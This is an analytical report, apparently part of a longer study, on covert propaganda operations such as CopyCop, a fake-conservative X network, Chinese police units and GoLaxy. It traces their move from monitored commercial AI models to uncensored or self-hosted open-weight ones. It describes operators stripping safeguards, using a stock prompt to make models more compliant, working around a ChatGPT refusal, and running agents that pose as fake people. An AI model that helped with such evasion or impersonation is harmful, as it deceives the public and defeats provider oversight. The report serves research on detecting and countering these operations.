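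According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla found that open-weight models match or nearly match closed ones in following instructions and in general knowledge, but closed models still lead in reasoning, finding information in long documents and complex agent tasks. In Axios's *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, compared using frontier AI for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole ...". Mozilla campaigns for open models, so Krikorian isn't a neutral judge.

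Blind votes by users support this. In rankings reported by IT之家, the top closed model led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 44 points for general chat. By the standard conversion, voters would prefer the closed model about 56% of the time, which is close to an even split. For building web pages, the lead was 139 points, or about 69%. These votes measure what chatbot users like and don't test propaganda, but writing a short comment is much closer to chat than to web development.

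Propaganda can still require skills that general model rankings don't measure. A comment has to read as if a local wrote it, and a model that writes good English may write clumsy Romanian or Hausa. Some operators also publish with very little review, as the faulty outputs on CopyCop's websites suggest. Skipping review saves on staff costs but makes the campaign easier to spot.

### An experiment with small local models

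Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether small models could keep up a political persona. The models were Qwen3 (30 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion), Mistral Small (24 billion) and Gemini Nano, which Google builds into its Chrome browser. Olejnik wrote eight personas, each with an ideology, a style and a tone, such as "far right, aggressive, sarcastic". For each persona, each model answered 180 posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. It replied once to the original post and once to rebut the comment that had won over the post's author, for a total of 11,520 replies across all models and personas.

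A local copy of Qwen3, rather than a person, scored each reply from 1 to 5 on style, tone and political stance, and the average of the three was the reply's "persona fidelity". The tested models averaged between 4.1 and 4.4 when Qwen3 was given only the persona and the reply. Differences between models were small, and the choice of persona affected scores more. When Qwen3 was also given the conversation, warm, motivational personas scored higher, while sarcastic or condescending ones mostly scored lower.

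Rebuttals led the personas to express stronger political views. Among the far-left and far-right personas, the share of replies that the judge rated as extreme rose from 42–64% to 69–85%, depending on the model. A separate score for ideological adherence rose from 3.4–3.7 to 3.9–4.1, out of a possible 4.6. But that score is partly based on how forceful the language is, so an angrier reply could score higher without adhering more closely to the persona's ideology.

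None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal, which suggests that an operator who wants partisan comments may not need an uncensored model. The same models might still refuse other requests, because arguing about politics in an assigned voice is milder than much of what operators ask for. The models were much less reliable at following the length instruction. Olejnik asked for about 300 characters, and only 3–25% of the direct replies and 20–59% of the rebuttals came within 20% of that.

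The automated judge may affect the cost of switching to a local model more than the scores do. If software can review the posts, most of the labour cost disappears, along with most of the penalty for using a weaker model, as in the last row of the table above. But Olejnik's experiment doesn't show that the judge would pick the same posts as a human operator. Qwen3 also graded its own replies, although it gave them the lowest persona scores of the four, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. A mean score of 4.2 can't be converted into an acceptance rate, and because the experiment didn't include a frontier model, it can't show how much an operator would lose by switching. All the replies were short and in English.

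Olejnik didn't test whether the replies changed anyone's mind. A 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which Olejnik summarises, comes closer to testing this. They further trained a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters to persuade, and in several settings it matched or beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Conversations dense with information persuaded best, but more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate, though accuracy may not matter to a propagandist.

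Olejnik argued that the risk of discovery makes monitored models too unreliable for covert operations, but the Russian and Iranian operators caught in 2026 had used them.

### What could speed or slow the move

Better small models would speed operators' move to local models. In the worked example, raising the local model's acceptance rate from 60% to 75% cuts the extra cost of switching by four fifths, while making generation free would leave that cost almost unchanged. Reliable automatic review would have an even larger effect, as would stricter refusals, quicker bans and more public exposure by providers, which make the monitored model more expensive to use.

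Ease of use may matter as much as cost. Musser noted that analysts in the 2010s expected a wave of Russian deepfakes, but these stayed a minor tool for years, and AI images became common only once simple image generators appeared. Propagandists who are content with a method that works may not look for the cheapest one, so simple programs for running a model at home could lead more operators to switch to local models than better benchmark scores would.

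Developers could slow operators' move to open-weight models by not releasing the weights of their best ones. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on research by the analyst firm RedMonk, described several steps in that direction. Meta went from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and Moonshot tightened its licence terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a permissive licence but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. Companies are also taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model. Covert operators are unlikely to respect a licence, so only delaying or withholding weights would make much difference.

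US limits on chip rentals to Chinese companies and closed developers' defences against distillation (training one model on another's outputs) could also hold back new open-weight models. But neither would affect models that people have already downloaded. RedMonk judged that open-weight models had become good enough for practical work by April 2026, or July at the latest, and writing short political comments takes less capability than that. If no new open-weight models came out, operators who use them to write reports or run agents would fall further and further behind users of closed models, while those who only need comments could keep using the models they have.

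## How a bot network on X and CopyCop left commercial models

In 2024, at least two influence operations seem to have replaced OpenAI's models with uncensored open-weight ones. One was a network of fake conservative accounts on X, and the other was CopyCop, the Russian network of fake news websites. Both accidentally published text that pointed to the models they used. The kind of model each adopted is fairly clear, but whose machines ran it is less clear, and explanations for the change are mostly guesswork.

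### 686 accounts that only replied

*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) described a network of at least 686 X accounts that had posted more than 130,000 times. The paper dated the first post to January 23, 2024, although its list of key findings puts the start in March.

The accounts only replied to other people's posts, and they didn't respond when someone answered them. Replying suited them because they had only 23.8 followers on average, most of them apparently fake, but people who read a senator's post may also see the replies under it. A typical reply had several dozen views. If the average was 30, the network collected about four million views in total, though many of those could have come from the same people. By mid-September the posts had 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or one reaction for every 23 posts. The network probably never left the lowest category on the Breakout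 Scale.

The profiles had European-sounding names and often pictures of Donald Trump, Christian symbols or soldiers. They supported Trump against Joe Biden and then Kamala Harris, and attacked four Democratic candidates for the Senate. In Republican primaries, they posted over 1,200 times for Frank LaRose in Ohio and over 2,800 times for Blake Masters in Arizona, both of whom lost. Other posts opposed a World Health Organization treaty on pandemics or defended a voter identification law in North Carolina. Many more were about sport, probably to make the accounts look ordinary.

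Linvill and Warren thought the network was too large and too technically sophisticated to be one enthusiast's hobby. They also thought its targets didn't suggest a foreign state, and considered a domestic campaign "possible, if not likely". This seems reasonable, since few foreign governments would care who won a Republican primary for one House seat in Arizona. But they inferred this from the targets alone, and they did not name an operator.

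### From OpenAI to Dolphin

On May 7, 2024, one of the accounts replied to Senator Sherrod Brown with a message identifying its writer as an AI language model trained by OpenAI. From June, the replies instead contained the name Dolphin, a family of uncensored models created by the developer Eric Hartford. Some replies ended with notes that repeated parts of the operator's instructions, such as keeping to the character limit, leaving out gambling or, in a post about immigration, not mentioning Israel. Others contained strange remarks about kittens, which Linvill and Warren traced to a stock instruction that Hartford had published to make Dolphin more compliant.

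The evidence for Dolphin is strong, because the name appeared often and the remarks about kittens match Hartford's instruction. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker, because Linvill and Warren quoted a single reply, and open-weight models trained on ChatGPT's answers sometimes generate text that wrongly identifies them as OpenAI's. An OpenAI model is still the simplest explanation, but only OpenAI could confirm it, using its records.

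None of these messages shows where Dolphin ran. The family includes a version with 7 billion parameters, which a good home computer can run. Hartford published the stock instruction with a much larger version, built on the Mixtral model from the French company Mistral. The operator could have run either version on a private machine or paid a third-party host to run it, and the replies on X would have looked the same. There is therefore good evidence that the operator adopted an uncensored open-weight model, but self-hosting is only a possibility.

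Nobody has documented why the operator switched. Avoiding refusals is an obvious possible reason, since the operator chose a model known for not refusing and added an instruction to make it even more compliant, though at least one of the published replies was still a refusal. But the operator may equally have lost an account or wanted to save money.

It is unclear whether Dolphin also contributed to the network's growth. The accounts posted fairly little until mid-June. On several days after that, they published more than 1,000 replies a day about the presidential race. But the increase came just before the Biden–Trump debate in late June, when any campaign about the election would have become busier.

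### Dougan, the GRU and the first CopyCop websites

Recorded Future, a US security company, gave the name CopyCop to a network of websites that mostly pose as local news outlets. The company treats Storm-1516 as another name for the network, but other researchers use Storm-1516 for a wider operation that also includes staged videos and influencers who spread them.

John Mark Dougan, a former US Marine and Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Russia in 2016, runs the websites. In November 2026 hackers published files from his devices. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that the files confirm that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, financed his work. In 2022 and 2023 Yuri Khoroshevsky, whom earlier media reports placed in Unit 29155 of Russian military intelligence, the GRU, regularly sent Dougan proof of payment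 for running the fake websites. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) reports that Khoroshevsky worked under cover as a deputy director of the think tank. It also reports that in May 2022 he asked Dougan to promote two Telegram channels' stories about US-backed laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia, which Dougan did immediately.

By March 2024 CopyCop had published over 19,000 articles, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024). That total excludes DCWeekly, an older website that Dougan also ran. The twelve newer sites took stories from outlets such as Fox News, Al Jazeera and the Russian *Gazeta*, used a language model to translate and slant them, and seem to have uploaded the results automatically every hour.

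The automation left evidence in the published articles. On one British-themed site, more than 90 articles contained the same instruction to rewrite French news from a conservative position hostile to President Macron's government. A note in another article listed whom the model should flatter, including Trump and Russia, and whom it should criticise.

Recorded Future judged it "very likely" that the models were OpenAI's. The published examples are better evidence that the operator used AI than that the AI was OpenAI's. A leaked instruction shows what the operator wanted, but the operator could have given it to any capable model. Some articles contained the phrase "an AI language model", which was typical of ChatGPT at the time but also appeared in other models' output. Recorded Future mentioned many additional markers, so its full case may be stronger than these examples.

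### What AI did for DCWeekly

The best measurement of what a propagandist gains from a language model comes from Dougan's older website, DCWeekly. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025, *PNAS Nexus*) compared the site's articles from before and after it adopted AI tools. Afterwards, the site published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, people also judged articles from both periods. Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, summarised the result as a significant rise in production with no loss of perceived credibility or persuasiveness.

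AI made DCWeekly more productive without making its articles more convincing. But a before-and-after comparison of one website can't fully separate the model's effect from other changes at the time, such as extra funding. Survey participants also probably pay more attention to an article than people who come across it online.

The articles also predate CopyCop's apparent move to Meta's Llama 3 models, so the survey can't show whether readers would find articles from a small uncensored model equally credible. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with CopyCop's later articles.

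### What changed after the exposure

Recorded Future published its findings on May 9, 2024. Over the next three days, CopyCop's operators registered nearly all of their 120 new website addresses, according to the company's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024). They moved websites from Russian to US servers and invented over 1,000 journalists. They also stopped using the visitor-counting software that had helped investigators find the earlier sites, so they no longer had detailed statistics on the new sites' readers.

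The new articles contained fewer traces of AI. Recorded Future took this as an attempt to hide the use of language models. It could also reflect a change of model, but there isn't enough evidence to tell.

The timing of the switch is therefore uncertain. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, so CopyCop can't have used it for the articles that Recorded Future found in March. In October 2024 *The Washington Post* linked Dougan to the GRU and reported that it had funded his own AI servers. If both accounts of which models he used are right, he probably switched between April and October.

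### The evidence for a local model

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) makes the fullest case for self-hosting. It claims that Dougan ran a language model on a server he controlled and that this model wrote CopyCop's articles. Some of the evidence supports the first claim much better than the second.

| Evidence | Dougan ran a local model | That model wrote CopyCop's articles |
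|---|---|---|
| Chatbot messages left in articles in 2025 | Weak | Weak |
| One message giving January 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff | Weak | Weak |
| A login page for Open WebUI on a site linked to Dougan, March 2025 | Moderate | Weak |
| Code that restarts Ollama, shown on French television, June 2025 | Strong | Moderate |
| Dougan's own remarks, January and June 2025 | Moderate | Moderate |
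| *The Washington Post* and the US Treasury on GRU-funded servers | Strong | Moderate |

The leaked messages show that a language model rewrote the articles and that nobody checked them properly. The messages look much the same whether the model runs on a company's machine or a private one.

Open WebUI gives users a chat page for models of their choice, often local ones, though it can also connect to commercial models. The login page was on Dougan's darkpulsar.ai domain, and Recorded Future linked that domain to a Russian server that had also hosted CopyCop websites. Dougan also takes on freelance projects, so the page may have been unrelated to CopyCop.

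The television footage is stronger evidence of self-hosting. The Python script on Dougan's screen contained a function to restart Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware. A customer of a chatbot company has no reason to write such a function, because the company runs the servers. But the footage doesn't show how many of CopyCop's articles came from that machine, and Dougan chose what to show the journalists.

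At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news and said that models needed training "from the Russian perspective". He mentioned an uncensored version of Llama and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Western models. In the June interview, he claimed to use his own models instead of commercial services.

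These statements suggest a motive, which the X network's case lacks. Dougan complained about the models' Western slant and didn't mention losing accounts. But he was speaking to people who might pay for a Russian alternative. He also has a record of grand claims, including that he was the hacker Guccifer 2.0, as Lyndell noted. He asked TASS for its articles, but that doesn't mean that TASS provided them or that he trained a model on them.

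The reports of GRU money come from outside Recorded Future, and the US Treasury imposed sanctions based on its finding. The payment records from the 2026 leak don't independently confirm that finding, though. The records Hock described are from 2022 and 2023, before Llama 3 existed, and covered the running of websites.

Dougan very likely ran a local model, and it likely wrote many of CopyCop's articles in 2025. The evidence doesn't show that he had given up commercial models.

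### Llama 3 or Llama 3.1

Recorded Future also tried to identify the exact model Dougan used, but this is the weakest part of its case. An article from February 2025 contained a message that gave the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, as January 2023. Recorded Future considered the closest match to be an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, though it put that model's cutoff at March 2023. It named the two most popular uncensored versions, Dolphin 2.9 and Lexi.

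This mixes up two generations of Llama. Meta's model cards, which describe each release, list a knowledge cutoff of March 2023 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and December 2023 for Llama 3.1. The versions of Dolphin 2.9 and Lexi that Recorded Future linked to are both built on Llama 3, as their full names show.

| Model | Cutoff on Meta's model card | Distance from January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
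| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | March 2023 | 2 months |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | December 2023 | 11 months |
| Llama 3.1, all sizes | December 2023 | 11 months |

Correcting the mistake strengthens Recorded Future's conclusion, because the two candidates belong to the generation with the closer cutoff date. But even an exact match would be weak evidence, because models often give the wrong cutoff when asked, as Recorded Future acknowledged, and an unrelated model could give the same date.

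Recorded Future singled out Dolphin and Lexi because they are popular. They are sensible first guesses, but a less popular version, or one that Dougan had fine-tuned himself, would fit the evidence just as well. Recorded Future's key findings call the two models "likely", while its detailed discussion says only that CopyCop is potentially using one of them.

If Dolphin is the right guess, CopyCop and the X network used models from the same family. That would suggest that both operators took a ready-made uncensored model instead of building their own, which fits Musser's point that propagandists adopt tools once they become easy to use. It wouldn't show that the two operations were connected, since anyone could download Dolphin.

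### Errors that readers could see

CopyCop's software requested articles from the new model as JSON, a format that lets a program pick out the headline, text and other parts. Sometimes the model returned a message about the request instead, and the software published that. One such message described the source text as unclear and included a request for more context.

In June 2025, two of the US-themed websites published an "exclusive" about a huge Russian attack supposedly coming in retaliation for Ukraine's drone strikes on Russian airbases. One of them, Silver City News, left in the model's closing notes about how the rewrite was meant to be clear and concise, with an objective tone. This was one of the false stories that CopyCop wanted people to notice, and other pro-Russian networks later spread it.

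Recorded Future argued that local, uncensored models probably make such mistakes more common, because removing refusals can damage a model's ability to follow instructions. That is plausible, especially for a model with only 8 billion parameters. But CopyCop published more than 90 articles containing one of its instructions while it was apparently still using OpenAI's models. Nobody has published the share of articles with visible errors before and after the switch, so it is unknown how much worse the local model was.

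Lack of review explains the errors in both periods. CopyCop seems to publish at least most of its articles without the checking that Musser's cost model assumes. The messages leaked into those articles help researchers connect its websites and show the public that the newspapers are fake.

### Growth to 300 websites

CopyCop kept growing despite the errors. Recorded Future counted at least 200 new websites between January and September 2025, on top of 94 aimed at Germany that it had already reported. At least 141 of the new sites posed as French media, and 35 targeted the United States. The operators also set up an invented fact-checking organisation, Truefact, with pages in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages the network hadn't used before.

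The count overstates how many separate publications CopyCop ran. Recorded Future's list for France has about 140 addresses, and more than 30 are mirrors, which repeat another site's content under a second address in case the first goes down. Of the 35 US websites, only six had carried CopyCop's own stories or received any mention on social media. The other 29 only republished rewritten news.

As of June 2024, the AI-written articles on CopyCop's new English-language sites had little to no amplification on social media, according to Recorded Future. The stories that spread were usually prepared by hand, often with fake witnesses or forged documents, and then promoted by friendly influencers. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought a former home of King Charles, and a single post about it got over 250,000 views in a day. Recorded Future wrote in 2025 that CopyCop's stories routinely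 reach categories three and four of the Breakout Scale and have reached category five. Those ratings mostly reflect the work of the forgers and influencers, so they are weak evidence of how well a local model writes propaganda.

The bulk articles make an invented newspaper look active before it publishes a forged story. Dougan also hopes that search engines and chatbots will pick them up and repeat their claims. A dull article with a clumsy ending may be good enough for this, which makes a small local model more attractive than it would be for persuading human readers.

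### What Dougan was using in 2026

The hacked files appeared on November 10, 2026, and included prompts to AI chatbots. *Voter Data Twisted as Proof of Fraud* reports that Dougan confirmed to NewsGuard that the leak was authentic, but he later told *The Irish Times* that someone had inserted fabricated material into it. The Journal therefore treated individual messages as leads to check in *What could I find among leaked laptop messages of a Russian operator*, and the chatbot prompts should be treated the same way.

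If the leaked prompts are genuine, Dougan hadn't left commercial models. Cybernews' *Claude AI targeted in pro-Russian propaganda scheme* reported that he had used Anthropic's Claude, Alibaba's Qwen and Open WebUI. He asked Claude for help with a "free speech" website for French speakers, including its name, and with a list of the operation's expenses. The campaigning blog Vatnik Soup, summarizing the reporting on the leak in *John Mark Dougan*, added that he asked Qwen to present protests against Trump as a Democratic plot before the 2026 midterm elections.

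Cybernews also wrote that Dougan used Claude to generate articles, but the Claude conversations it described are about planning and administration. He may have used Claude, a monitored model, for those tasks and a local model to write articles in bulk, or Claude may have written some of the articles too. He may never have stopped using commercial models, even in 2025, when he was promoting his own.

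Qwen's role is just as unclear. Alibaba offers it as a chatbot but also publishes open-weight versions, and Dougan could have run one of those through Open WebUI. In that case he may simply have replaced Llama with a newer model.

A notice from Reporters Without Borders, which Karem reposted in *WARNING*, described an "AI content generator" that Dougan uses to turn real news into pro-Kremlin articles. It also said he had supplied CopyCop with content. His company Keltus also builds websites with pro-Chinese content. The notice doesn't name the generator's model. So there is good evidence that Dougan's article-generating operation still existed in 2026, but no firm public evidence of which model it used.

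In one prompt, Dougan told Claude that he was producing 43,000 articles a month. Cybernews put the operation's cost at about $23,000 a month, or roughly 53 cents an article. That is close to the 44 cents Musser estimated for a single human-written social media post. Dougan gave the article count while complaining that he couldn't afford the work, so he may have inflated it to ask for more money.

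The model was probably a small part of that bill. If each article takes 700 tokens, 43,000 articles a month come to about 30 million tokens. A small local model writing 50 tokens a second on one machine would produce them in about a week.

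## Campaigns built on open Chinese models

CopyCop and the X network seem to have moved to versions of American and French models. More recent campaigns have reportedly used Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Operators can download either model or use it through a hosted service, so knowing which model they used doesn't establish whose machine ran it. News reports usually call both arrangements "open-source AI". None of the cases below includes public proof that the operators hosted a model themselves.

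| Case | Model named | Evidence of self-hosting | Source of the claim about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese police "cyber special operations" | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 | Claimed but unconfirmed | The operator's own work reports, which OpenAI saw |
| GoLaxy, a Chinese contractor | DeepSeek | None public | The company's claims, and researchers who read its leaked files |
| Iranian network on Instagram and Facebook | A Chinese open-weight model, not named | General statements only | US officials |
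| Chinese state-backed agents | A Chinese open-weight model, not named | General statements only | US officials |
| IntelEye, an Israeli company | DeepSeek | General statements only | Its co-founder, who confirmed it |
| A second Israeli company | A Chinese open-weight model, not named | Some evidence against | News reports; Meta mentioned only an AI platform's API |

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

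In mid-October 2025 a user asked ChatGPT for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. OpenAI linked the user to Chinese law enforcement.

The draft plan had six parts:

- post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi
- attack her position on immigration, partly through complaints to politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents
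- stir up anger about the cost of living, using fake accounts and local internet users
- accuse her of far-right sympathies
- turn attention from China to US tariffs
- spread cheerful comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped for a while. At the end of October, the user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign that was clearly already running. The report covered the first five parts of the plan and left out Inner Mongolia. So the refusal kept OpenAI's model out of the planning but didn't prevent the campaign.

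The report listed hashtags that OpenAI could search for. One of them, Japanese for "right-wing symbiont", began appearing in late October on X, the blogging service Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site. In November, accounts began using a more idiomatic version of the phrase, so the person or software that wrote the first version probably didn't have perfect Japanese.

Hardly anyone saw the material. By November 28, no video on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. OpenAI probably missed part of the campaign, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

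OpenAI didn't think its models had produced any of the posts it found, but there is no direct evidence that a Chinese open-weight model wrote them. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, which suggests an image generator. Police staff could have written the short texts themselves, as they had in earlier campaigns. The Takaichi case shows that the operators could do without ChatGPT, but it doesn't show what they used instead.

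### What the police reports claim about local models

The same user regularly asked ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations", the user's name for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. One report put the number of operators in the user's province at 300, and others mentioned similar teams in other provinces. The user described thousands of accounts, more than 300 foreign platforms and over 100 tactics. In one case, operators allegedly posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident.

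According to these reports, the teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, content and internal documents. They relied mainly on locally run open-weight models, most of them Chinese. According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8. The first two are language models. YOLOv8 recognises objects in images, so it would be more useful for surveillance than for writing propaganda. OpenAI said it could not independently confirm the claim about the models.

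There are decent reasons to take the claim seriously. The user was asking for help with routine paperwork and had no obvious reason to mislead a chatbot about it. Several of the user's other claims also matched public evidence:

- The user described a website that published dissidents' personal details under the title "pro-Japan exhibition hall". OpenAI had already found a website with that title in 2024.
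- The user described a fake obituary and gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian. Voice of America had reported in 2023 that such images were spreading on the Chinese internet.
- The user described fake Bluesky accounts in the names of dissidents. OpenAI found five that impersonated one of them, Hui Bo, all created on the same day in December 2024.

But these matches confirm only what the operators published or built. A model trial inside a police office leaves no public trace to compare with the report. Some of the confirmed work also predates the models named. The false obituary spread in August 2023, over a year before Alibaba released Qwen2.5 and about 17 months before DeepSeek released R1.

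A team that has "experimented" with a model may never have used it in a campaign. Chinese officials also have an incentive to report such trials. The government's "AI+" initiative promotes AI across many areas of administration, including mass surveillance (Ohlberg, 2026, *Outsourcing Influence*), so a unit that hadn't tried DeepSeek in 2025 might have looked slow to adopt AI.

If the claim is true, this is the largest organisation known to have tried self-hosted models for influence operations. It would also be a clear case of an operator using both self-hosted and hosted models, because someone there still used ChatGPT to edit the reports. OpenAI learned about the local models only through that use of ChatGPT.

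### 50,000 posts and few reactions

In one update, the user recorded that the unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. The unit produced this count itself and presumably wanted to impress the document's readers, so there is little reason to think it understates the unit's success. Some of the shares may have come from the unit's other accounts.

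The user didn't say how many of the 50,000 posts a language model wrote, so we can't use the figure to judge how well DeepSeek or Qwen writes propaganda. It suggests that a shortage of text wasn't the unit's main problem. A better model might have improved the hashtag's Japanese but couldn't have given the accounts an audience.

However, low view counts are a poor measure of some of this work, because a campaign to wear down one dissident can succeed if only that person sees it. The user's reports mentioned targets who lost followers, posted less or gave up. OpenAI couldn't verify most of this, but it did find in November 2025 that X had restricted Hui Bo's account. That account and those of two other targets were still active.

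### GoLaxy's leaked files

Chinese state bodies also buy this kind of work from companies. The best-documented supplier is GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded in 2010 by a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Defense One (2025) described its work as aligned with Beijing's security priorities, but noted that nobody has publicly confirmed that the government directly controls it.

The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* tells how the leak came to light. In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, an adviser at Vanderbilt University, a link to a collection of Chinese PDFs. (This is not the Goldstein who led the 2023 forecast.) Goldstein read them with the help of a language model, then brought in Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist who was at first "very skeptical". They later made the files public through Vanderbilt in *The GoLaxy Documents*. When *The New York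 Times* asked GoLaxy for comment, the company denied the account, and pages about its government relationships began to disappear from its website.

The 399 pages describe a product called GoPro, or the "Smart Propaganda System". The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* summarised an analysis of the files by Doublethink Lab, a research organisation in Taipei. The system has four parts:

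1. It collects political news and social media posts every day and tracks which stories are gaining attention.
2. It picks targets. GoLaxy claimed to have sifted 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users to find about 3,000 important ones and more than 100 opinion leaders.
3. It uses AI to write texts, reword them in several styles and fit them to an audience.
4. It publishes them through hundreds of fake accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, which staff control from one dashboard.

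A language model is most obviously useful in the third part. GoLaxy's documents identify the fourth as a bottleneck, because it is hard to build many convincing accounts without the platforms noticing.

### Where DeepSeek fits in

Published accounts disagree about what GoLaxy used DeepSeek for. According to The Record, the company used it to bring its invented personas to life, but the article doesn't quote a document that names the model. The Online Citizen's summary mentions AI writing tools without saying which model they used. Ohlberg reported a more modest use, saying GoLaxy is one of several companies that claim DeepSeek's products have made their public opinion monitoring more effective. Monitoring means reading and sorting other people's posts, and a company can do much of that without publishing anything.

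GoLaxy also can't have used DeepSeek for most of the work in the files, because much of it is too old. The Hong Kong targeting dates from around the national security law of 2020. A dashboard on US politics covers the 117th Congress, which ended in January 2023, and a weekly report on Taiwanese opinion covers the last days of November 2023. DeepSeek released R1, the model that Chinese companies rushed to adopt, in January 2025, three months before Goldstein received the files. R1 was therefore at most a late addition to a system that GoLaxy had been building for years.

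Ohlberg explained that Chinese firms have plenty of staff who can comment on domestic websites, but few who write foreign languages well enough to pass as locals. A model can fill some of that gap, so GoLaxy would have reason to want one even if no American provider had ever banned it. The company may therefore never have switched from a monitored model, and may instead have added a domestic one to a business that had relied on human writers and simpler software.

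### What GoLaxy sold and what it ran

Much of the leak is sales material. GoLaxy staff apparently prepared the GoPro pitch for leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so it would have presented the system at its most impressive. Other pages describe plans, including a project to create at least 100 virtual personas that could chat in Mandarin, Taiwanese Hokkien and English across ten scripted situations. That plan doesn't show that the personas were used on real people.

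There is much less evidence of live operations. Doublethink Lab identified four social media accounts that it was confident GoLaxy ran, far fewer than the hundreds in the pitch. GoLaxy engineers whose names and photographs appear in the files had followed or befriended two of the four. Ohlberg reported that researchers found the accounts in the files to be at an early stage, with no sign yet of sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing in April 2026, and human operators ran most of what the industry sold.

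GoLaxy's data collection looks more real. The files include 170 detailed profiles of Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person in Taiwan. The client list includes the Taiwan Affairs Office and Unit 61716, an army unit that oversees psychological operations against Taiwan. The list is the company's own, but Chinese firms in this business commonly advertise such clients, and GoLaxy had publicly named security and military bodies.

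It is unknown whether GoLaxy hosted DeepSeek itself. According to Ohlberg, Chinese companies either build R1 directly into their products or base their own models on it. The second approach normally requires the weights, but the public evidence doesn't show which approach GoLaxy took.

It may not matter much whether a Chinese state contractor like GoLaxy runs the model itself or uses DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek could in principle review prompts sent to its servers, but as a Chinese company it would have little reason to ban one of the army's suppliers or publish a report about it. American providers would see none of the prompts in either case.

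### The agent campaigns of 2026

On September 18, 2026, *The New York Times* reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used open Chinese models to run agents that operated other software with little supervision. According to *The Jerusalem Post*'s summary of the report, hundreds of agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, then filled them with posts about politics and current events. US officials called it one of the first times that agents on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

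The officials traced the Iranian and Chinese activity to state-backed groups and the rest to two private companies in Israel. The officials didn't consider the campaigns especially skilful. According to Anews, a Turkish outlet, the newspaper called the campaigns relatively crude but significant because they automated work that used to need many people.

Ynet's *צבאות הבוטים" של איראן וסין, החשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli account of the same story, makes the strongest self-hosting claim. It describes open models as running on private servers and reports that the groups removed the safeguards before connecting the models to agents. Al Bayan's *الاستخبارات الأمريكية تفكك شبكة «وكلاء ذكاء اصطناعي» إيرانية على وسائل التواصل*, from the United Arab Emirates, gives a more qualified account. It reports that operators disabled the safeguards in some cases, and quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution,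 a US think tank, as saying that people *can* run open models independently of their developers.

That point applies to open weights in general and doesn't establish where any of these agents ran. Even the removal of safeguards wouldn't show where they ran, because a third-party host can also serve an altered model. US intelligence agencies may well have better evidence, such as intercepted messages or access to servers, but none of it is public. IntelEye confirmed that it used DeepSeek, but the other claims about the models can't be checked.

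### An Iranian network with 79,400 followers

Three weeks before the newspaper's story, Meta described what appears to be the same Iranian network in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). Meta said it had removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts that its investigators linked to people in Iran. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, which fits the "nearly 80,000" followers in the later reports. The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* also treated the two networks as one campaign.

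The operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They ran meme accounts that criticised Republicans and commented on immigration and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. All their connections came through US and Canadian addresses. They also tagged journalists and politicians, hoping to collaborate, and sent some of them direct messages. According to a Meta spokesperson in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), none had agreed. Meta rated the network's reach as "moderate" and its engagement as "meaningful but limited", which is better than most state-backed campaigns achieve.

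Meta said that the operators of the Iranian network had generated some of its content with AI, but it didn't name a model or confirm that agents ran the network. Separately, Meta wrote that several networks had experimented with automation, but the example it gave was Israeli. Axios reported that the Iranian tactics weren't especially novel, which would be an odd description if agents had been doing everything.

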